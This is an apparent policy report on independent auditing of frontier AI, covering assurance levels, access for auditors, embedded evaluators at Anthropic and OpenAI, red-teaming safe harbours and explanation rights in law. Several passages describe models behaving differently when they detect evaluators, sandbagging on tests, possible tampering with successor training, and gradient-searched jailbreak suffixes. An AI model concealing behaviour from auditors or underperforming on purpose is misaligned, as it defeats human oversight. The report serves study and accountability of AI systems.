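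| AAL-4, very high | Continuous work by several teams, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware itself | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A more skilled tester might have found such evidence, and readers would learn very little about the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues count the non-profit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level.

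AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they have checked themselves. They could catch a developer that published only its favorable test results, or one whose staff ignored the release policy. But they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Accountants similarly distinguish error from fraud, and AAL-1 and AAL-2 are designed mostly to find errors.

At AAL-3, auditors can inspect every activity unless there is an agreed reason to exclude it, and someone other than the developer pays them. Even so, Brundage and colleagues would not expect readers to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high if they think the company would exploit any chance to cheat. AAL-4 is meant for those readers. It borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties and could be used to check whether American and Chinese developers are keeping to a shared agreement.

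Brundage and colleagues guessed, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

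### How much can testing prove?

An AAL-1 audit leans heavily on tests, and simple arithmetic shows how little a clean set of results can rule out. Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 independent requests for dangerous help and it refuses every one. If *p* is the true chance that it fails on any one request, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The auditor wants the largest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

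(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001

The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model fails no more than about once in 1,000 requests. If people make ten million such requests a day, there could be as many as about 10,000 failures daily. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the auditor cannot tell from this test. The auditor would need about 30 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day.

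The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will make. Attackers can break this assumption by trying different wordings until one works, then sharing it. A good audit therefore includes red-teaming as well as a count of how often failures occur.

Auditors face a more awkward problem if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did, which makes the change in behaviour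 harder to spot.

If a model disguises its behaviour during an audit, more trials will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves under examination, and the auditor needs to know how it behaves in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real conversations do not help auditors anticipate new problems. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he said of the disguised behaviour.

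Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-2 auditors examine a model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The audit therefore depends partly on interpretability research. Auditors who cannot yet detect sandbagging reliably this way have more reason to study incident records and interview staff, because neither depends on how the model behaves in a test.

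### Whose standard should the auditor use?

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises or whether what it did was good enough, and a company can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose a developer's policy says only that it will test each major model for hacking ability before release. The developer could pass an audit against that policy even if it released a model that scored alarmingly high, because the policy set no limit. A rival that had promised to withhold any model above a certain score could fail its audit for releasing a less dangerous one. If customers see only "passed" and "failed", they will reward the company that promised less.

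Checking whether a company keeps its promises requires no agreement about how safe is safe enough, and it can expose a company that misleads the public. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows a similar principle. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, and legislators who wrote detailed rules too early might entrench bad ones.

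Cybersecurity firms already sell a comparable service, the SOC 2 examination, in which an auditor checks whether a company has set up internal controls and follows them. Guha and colleagues think this approach could adapt to new technology far more easily than fixed technical standards. They doubt it would make compliance cheaper, and they warn that standards written within the industry are more likely to serve its interests.

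An outside standard lets readers compare companies, but frontier AI has few usable ones. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive requirements in existing regulations, which generally oblige a developer to have a safety policy but specify much less about its contents. An auditor can supplement the policy with international standards, industry practice and expert advice. But the more the auditor relies on advice, the more the result depends on which experts they asked.

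The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness. The companies that signed it agreed to let outsiders assess whether their safety controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do this or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there are standards to audit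 against, and those standards will be the companies' own. The pledges are voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors' work.

### Can audits come before standards?

Guha and colleagues argue that much of an audit's authority comes from uniform standards. In accounting, reporting standards set out how a company must present its finances, including when it may count a sale as revenue, and auditing standards set out how the auditor must check the result. AI has no settled equivalent of either. If a law requires auditors to confirm that a system "does not discriminate", each auditor has to decide what discrimination means, so the favourable reports a buyer compares may be based on different tests.

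Vague rules also produce inconsistent judgements. Guha and colleagues cite research in which health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to record a major violation. Training and peer review improved their consistency, which suggests that AI auditors could improve too, but they would need clear rules to be trained on.

Standards can take a long time to write. US government researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967. A standard on fingerprint ridges appeared in 1986, and one that allowed different scanning systems to work together followed in 1993. International committees have been working on AI standards since 2017. By one estimate, a company spends more than $300,000 a year for a single engineer to take part, so large companies can afford more influence than small ones or campaign groups.

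Some of the delay comes from disagreements that engineers cannot settle. If an employer protects applicants' privacy by not recording their sex, an auditor cannot calculate an impact ratio by sex. Whoever writes the standard has to decide whether privacy or testing for bias takes priority. Legislators who ask for systems that are fair, private, accurate and explainable all at once leave such choices to the auditor or the company.

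Guha and colleagues recommend third-party audits for checking what companies claim. They consider single-purpose tools, such as hiring software, better suited to audits than platforms that run dozens of algorithms together. They object to laws that require audits against broad principles on the assumption that someone will work out the details.

Much of *Frontier AI Auditing* works as a reply to them, though it does not rebut them directly. Brundage and colleagues accept that there are no sufficiently detailed, widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. They would start auditing anyway, because an auditor can settle many questions of fact without such criteria, such as whether the company ran the test it described, whether it left out bad results, and whether customers are using the model it tested. At present, outsiders usually have to take the developer's word on these questions.

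They also warn against fixing standards too firmly. Once companies know which measurement decides whether they pass, they have an incentive to improve the measurement without reducing the risk, as the employer did by cutting men from the shortlist. Standards that take years to revise will also fall behind models that change within months. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals and let auditors keep changing the methods. Another reason to begin early, according to Singer and colleagues, is that verified information from companies can help governments write better rules later.

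The history of accounting supports both sides. Auditors were examining company finances by the middle of the nineteenth century, long before the United States had standard accounting rules, so audits can begin without them. But American regulators standardised financial accounting only after the stock market crash of 1929, and a safety advocate would not want to wait for a comparable crisis in AI. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry standards body to test advanced models before release.

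The replies are convincing for audits of factual claims, and a law could require such audits now. They are much weaker for any certificate that a model is safe or fair, because someone must first decide how much risk or inequality is acceptable. Until that is decided, an auditor can report that a developer kept its promises, but customers must judge for themselves whether those promises were adequate.

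## How much access do auditors need?

To confirm that a developer kept its promises, an auditor needs evidence that the developer has not hand-picked. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguished between querying a model (black-box access), inspecting its weights and internal activity (white-box access), and studying the data, records and people behind it ("outside-the-box" access). Audits of leading models at the time relied mostly on queries. Casper and colleagues argued that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much closer scrutiny. They also wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need that information to interpret an audit that finds no problems.

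### Testing a model from outside

Black-box access is enough to prove that a fault exists. An auditor who gets a model to write working malicious code has shown that it can, without seeing the weights. Queries also suit much of the ethics community's work. An auditor can send a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores, even if the vendor refuses to explain how the tool works.

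Clean results are harder to interpret. Suppose the general-purpose model turns down every request for help with a cyberattack. It may not know how to help, it may know but have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the requests before they reached it. Customers would see no difference between these cases, but a filter offers no protection if someone uses a stolen copy or an internal version without it. Casper and colleagues objected that black-box auditors cannot test the parts of a system separately, learn little about how it responds to inputs nobody tried, and can give the developer few clues about how to repair a fault.

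Auditors have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, criticises this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of the model. Apollo Research notes that tests of the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The organisation sells its services to developers and would gain from deeper audits, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

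### Looking inside the model

With the weights, an auditor can search for failures instead of guessing. Say the auditor wants to know whether any string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), added to a dangerous request, would make the model comply. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings is:

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

Nobody could try every possible string. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates how much a small change to each part of the input would push the model towards complying, and use it to choose which strings to try next. If this search also fails, the model could still have a weakness, but the auditor has much better evidence against one than a few thousand guesses would provide.

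White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune the model, which means giving it a little extra training. If a model that seemed poor at hacking becomes good at it after brief fine-tuning, it probably had most of the ability already, but the auditor has to make sure that the extra training did not teach it the skill. Auditors also need white-box access to check the network's activity for signs of sandbagging, though these checks are still unreliable.

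A developer can also offer intermediate access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit evaluator METR assessed the risks from AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. An auditor can learn a lot from this text without holding the weights, if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

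The weights do not record how people use the model. Even the complete weights would not show an auditor who approved a release, whether managers ignored a bad test result, or how often an employer overrides the hiring tool's rankings.

### Documents, data and staff

An auditor needs records and interviews to answer those questions. Training data can also show why a system produced a result, which queries alone don't show. The hiring tool's data might show that the vendor trained it to imitate managers who had hired few women. If a general-purpose model's training data include the questions from a safety test, the auditor knows to give less weight to the model's score on that test.

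METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. For the first review, from October 2025, METR received drafts with and without redactions and then asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, drew on evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

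Readers of the public version of the August 2026 report can miss how close Anthropic may have been to doubling the speed of its research with AI. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

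The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Querying the models, however often, would not have settled this, because the question was how fast the company's research was moving.

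Auditors still depend on the company for most of these documents, and the people they interview are its employees. They can compare what managers say with computer logs, which are harder to alter afterwards. Even complete records may not lead to a firm conclusion. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine its operators. She wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards from it, but developers are reluctant to allow this.

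### Theft, trade secrets and privacy

Developers worry most that someone will steal the weights, because they can't take back a stolen copy. Auditors can also be targets. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of its network that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

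An auditor can study a model's weights without taking a copy of them. Casper and colleagues proposed that the auditor could work on the developer's premises, or send instructions to a secure remote system that runs the analysis and returns only the results. Either way, the auditor could still calculate gradients or fine-tune the model. The remote system has to accept tests that its designers did not anticipate, or the developer ends up choosing the methods.

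Trade secrets are harder to protect because an auditor can remember them after the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having AI software summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly, though an auditor would then have to trust the software. Companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their networks.

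Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have considered stricter measures, including having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two AI companies at once. Engineers may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and few people have the skills to do this work, so barring them from working at two companies would make evaluators harder to find. Reuters also reports that information about a model's risks can overlap with what the company considers its most valuable secrets. Redacting trade secrets can therefore remove the evidence that readers most need.

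An auditor who wants to see how people use a chatbot may need to read their conversations, some of which will contain medical details or confidential work. The company can supply a sample with names removed and let the auditor read it only on site. Removing names works less well in a bias audit, which may test whether the chatbot treats users differently because of their name or sex. For tests that involve knowledge of weapons, a government can limit the work to people with security clearance, although this shrinks an already small pool of experts and gives officials a say in who may audit.

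### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. Under his plan, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models.

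*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by the AI policy research group GovAI, recommended that such arrangements include continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. The evaluators would first examine how well the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the aims their developers intended. These are safety concerns, and examining them would not help a job applicant whom a hiring tool had treated unfairly.

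Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic says it intends any redactions to be narrow, and it cannot veto METR's reports. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports before publication.

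OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to sign, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

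| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Six people, with use of internal systems close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Whatever each assessor's agreed project requires |
| **Who sets the scope** | Anthropic defined a broad role, within which METR can follow leads | OpenAI and each assessor agree it in advance |
| **Who may publish** | METR, with no company veto | Each assessor |
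| **What the company can hold back** | Information it requires METR to redact | Confidential information, and it can request a delay |
| **Who can end it** | Anthropic can withdraw access, and METR can leave | OpenAI can decline to continue, and so can an assessor |

An agreed scope can help, because an assessor with a definite question is more likely to reach an answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each evaluation around a specific safety claim by the developer, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. If the scope is narrow, the company may offer only claims it expects to withstand testing.

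Outsiders have already found problems this way. Two 2026 METR studies, listed in its *Updates*, found weaknesses in how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own AI agents.

The right to publish looked weaker three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explained that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, but redactions on this scale are hard to describe as "narrow". METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore knew how much they were taking on trust, whereas HireVue's critics could not establish this from a report behind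 a non-disclosure agreement.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had predicted before the team started work that METR would not be a meaningful check. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties, he says, would probably have to withdraw from an audit. His criticism is strongest on authority. METR's ties did not stop it from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, but it can't compel Anthropic to act on that disagreement.

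### What would a legal right of access change?

A developer that grants access voluntarily can also refuse it. The UK government's AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test their models. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not be able to test new models from either company. But on 3 December the Foreign Office said in a written answer, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment. These accounts may be compatible, since the Foreign Office did not say that the institute tests all of those models.

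Members of Parliament have had the same difficulty with METR's redacted report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a company can keep information from the public and still show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

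A statutory right of access could settle that argument by guaranteeing a regulator the complete report. It could also let the auditor or the regulator choose which systems, records and staff to examine, and stop the developer from ending the audit after an unwelcome finding. If the two sides disputed a redaction, a regulator or court could decide whether the passage was a trade secret. A legislature could go further and have the state assign the evaluators, the approach in California's AB 1.

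Access rights of this kind are normal in the other industries that Raji and colleagues surveyed. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and that these developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

A right of access would not solve Cotra's problem, because a regulator with every document might still be unable to tell how dangerous a model is. It would also create more places where secrets could leak. A sensible statute would match an auditor's access to the question being investigated. An auditor checking the hiring tool's selection rates would receive the decision records but not the source code, while one checking a general-purpose model for hidden abilities could fine-tune it on the developer's premises.

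### Researchers with no agreement

Journalists, academics and hobbyists have exposed many AI failures without any contract with the developer. They mostly have black-box access through the public product, and the company's terms of service may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, as red-teamers do. The company can close a researcher's account or, in the worst case, sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules on reporting their findings. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts, with an independent review if the company believed someone was abusing the scheme. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use if they lose the accounts they need for testing.

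A company's promise cannot bind prosecutors or other people who might sue, which is a reason to put the protection into law. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for research and auditing, available only to people who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a gap in liability. A tester who tricks a model into producing dangerous instructions and reports it privately would deserve protection, but one who used the model to break into a hospital's computers should still be liable for the damage.

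Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. Software companies have long run programmes for reporting security bugs, and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed something similar for AI. Researchers would use a standard form, developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws as well as security bugs, and a shared centre would pass on flaws that affect several companies' models. Sharing matters because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

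AI flaws are difficult to report. A software bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the same steps, whereas a model may give a discriminatory answer once in 200 attempts and behave differently after the next update. A useful report therefore has to include the version, the settings and the number of attempts. Deciding when to publish is also difficult. Publishing a method of attack before the developer has fixed the fault can help criminals, but a researcher who agrees to wait indefinitely gives the developer little reason to fix it.

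## What could a law requiring interpretable AI demand?

An auditor who receives a model's weights may still be unable to tell what they do. A legislature could respond by requiring AI that people can understand, but it would have to specify who must understand what. Drafters can choose from at least five duties.

| Duty | Who owes it, and to whom | How a company could show compliance | Position in December 2026 |
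|---|---|---|---|
| **Explain a decision** | The organisation behind the decision or score, to the person affected | The explanation, which a regulator can check against the system | In force in some form in the US, the EU and South Korea |
| **Use a readable model** | The organisation that uses the model, to the people it judges | The model itself, or tests showing that no readable model does as well | No general requirement |
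| **Inform deployers** | The vendor, to the organisation that uses the system | Instructions and test results | In EU law, but postponed |
| **Inspect a frontier model's internals** | The developer, to a regulator and the public | A report of the methods and findings | No direct requirement |
| **Keep written reasoning readable** | The developer, to whoever monitors the model | Transcripts, training records and monitoring tests | No direct requirement |

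### Explaining a decision to the person affected

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. For scores built from points, the official commentary on the rule suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant earned 5 points for length of credit history when that group averaged 20, 10 for past repayments against 18, and 22 for income against 25. The shortfalls are 15, 8 and 3, so the lender would name length of credit history first and past repayments second.

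A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned in 2022 that lenders cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. The notices can still contain very little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or why it mattered.

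European law covers more kinds of decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its introductory recitals, and lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed.

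The EU's Court of Justice confirmed that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information that made her credit standing look very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed much more, including the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the company's account.

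The EU judges asked for a shorter explanation. CK was entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in terms she could understand. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would meet this duty, and having a complicated system did not exempt the company from it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which software can work out even for an opaque network.

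The judges also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that believes an explanation would reveal them must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied people an explanation if it would reveal trade secrets.

The words "actually applied" set a higher standard than many explanation tools can guarantee. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, point out that people can manipulate SHAP, a popular method that divides responsibility for a prediction among the inputs, so that it credits harmless features while the model relies on sensitive ones. A vendor could send every rejected applicant a clear but false explanation. The applicants would have no way to tell, though a regulator with access to the system might.

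An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve whatever the hiring tool recommends. The Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning would probably cover a hiring score that managers almost always follow.

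Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments that would replace the general ban on automated decisions with a more permissive rule, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the national governments' draft appeared to have dropped this change. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the European Parliament, as the privacy journalist Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

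Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision that seriously affected them, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even when a human makes the final decision, and it covers most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. The request goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The vendor only has to give the deployer the necessary information, according to Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86*.

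Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but applicants may struggle to use it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change Article 86 but postponed the rules it depends on. The rules that classify uses such as hiring as high-risk, and the employer's duty to tell applicants that it is using such a system, will not apply until 2 December 2027. The amended act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are already on the market by then, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption extends to Article 86, so a private employer could keep using an old hiring tool and never owe anyone an explanation under it. Courts may read the text more generously to applicants.

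South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It entitles people affected by AI to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. A company with an opaque model could therefore argue that an explanation isn't technically possible, an argument the EU judges refused to accept. Businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, such as tools for hiring or assessing loans, must have a plan for providing explanations. The Korean government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

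### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the EU judges gave their answer in February 2025. The dispute was over a contract worth €10 a month. *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), by the technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, had already argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use explanations of algorithms, and that relying on individuals to police these systems is a "transparency fallacy". Even someone who wins may correct only their own case, while the company keeps using the same system on everyone else.

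A truthful explanation can also leave a person with nothing to contest. If the hiring tool marked an applicant down for a two-year gap in employment, and she did have that gap, she has no error to correct. She might have a discrimination claim if the tool's treatment of gaps disadvantages women, but an explanation of her own result would not show that.

Defenders of explanation rights reply that a good explanation need not require expertise. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people the smallest change that would have produced a different result. In simplified form, their method searches for altered data *x′* that minimise:

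λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the altered data, *y* is the score the person wanted, and *d* measures how much the data have changed. λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching *y*.

Under the simple points system for hiring, an applicant with a licence and two years' experience had five of the seven points she needed. She could reach seven by passing the work test or by gaining two more years of experience. Telling her about the test is far more useful, because she could take it next week. A company that decides which answer to give can pick the less useful one, or the one less likely to provoke a complaint. But if she learns from the explanation that the tool recorded no licence when she has one, she can ask for a correction.

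The duty can also influence a company before anyone complains, because a lender that must state its reasons has to be able to find them. The GDPR allows non-profit groups to bring complaints on individuals' behalf, and data-protection regulators can demand information from companies.

These replies are good reasons to keep explanation rights, but not to make them the main defence against discrimination. A bias audit can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see, though it would probably miss the applicant whose licence went unrecorded.

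### Requiring a model that people can read

A law could avoid the problem of false explanations by banning models that need them. Rudin made this case in the 2019 journal version of her paper, using COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica had analysed. COMPAS is proprietary and can draw on more than 130 items of information about a defendant. Rudin compared it with a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS had found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict a new arrest within two years if the defendant:

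- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else, and they were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant's lawyer can check the age and criminal record, and can argue that a court should not penalise someone for being young or male. With a secret score, someone could lose their liberty because of an unnoticed typing error in one of the many inputs. The rules may still be unfair, partly because arrest records reflect where the police choose to patrol.

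Rudin argued that a readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one when the data consist of well-defined items such as age and number of offences, although many people assume otherwise. If many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

She suggested two possible mandates. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same problem. The stricter mandate would be difficult to enforce, because a company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to look hard for a readable alternative, and the regulator might have to build one itself. The milder one has a similar weakness, but buyers would at least see a comparison and could ask why the vendor's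 readable model was so poor.

Governments can also set such conditions when they buy AI systems. Shen and colleagues examined a World Economic Forum procurement guide that several countries, including the UK, India and Brazil, had piloted. Under the guide, public institutions cannot rely on black-box algorithms to justify decisions affecting citizens' rights, but they can adjust their demands to how a system will be used.

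Rudin's argument does not carry over to language models. CORELS chose among a few facts whose meaning was already clear and had only two possible answers, whereas a language model has to respond to almost any text. No readable model can do that as well, so even Rudin's stricter mandate would allow the black box for open-ended tasks. But the mandate could stop an employer from asking a chatbot to rank job applicants if a points system did the job equally well.

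### Telling deployers what an output means

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. An employer that buys a hiring tool, for example, needs to know what a score of 62 means before it can use the score sensibly or explain a rejection. The vendor's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where relevant, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and any features that help explain its output.

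A neural network could meet this requirement without anyone understanding its weights. The vendor might tell employers that 70% of applicants with scores above 60 went on to pass a work test, but that the tool was much less reliable for people changing careers. A recruiter could then decide when to ignore the score. Vendors would usually show compliance with documents and test results. A stricter regulator could give recruiters the instructions and some applications that the tool had misjudged, and see how many mistakes they caught.

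The amendments of July 2026 postponed Article 13 as well. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up the necessary authorities. Until December 2027, an employer who receives a request under Article 86 cannot use Article 13 to get the relevant information from the vendor, and would have to rely on the purchase contract.

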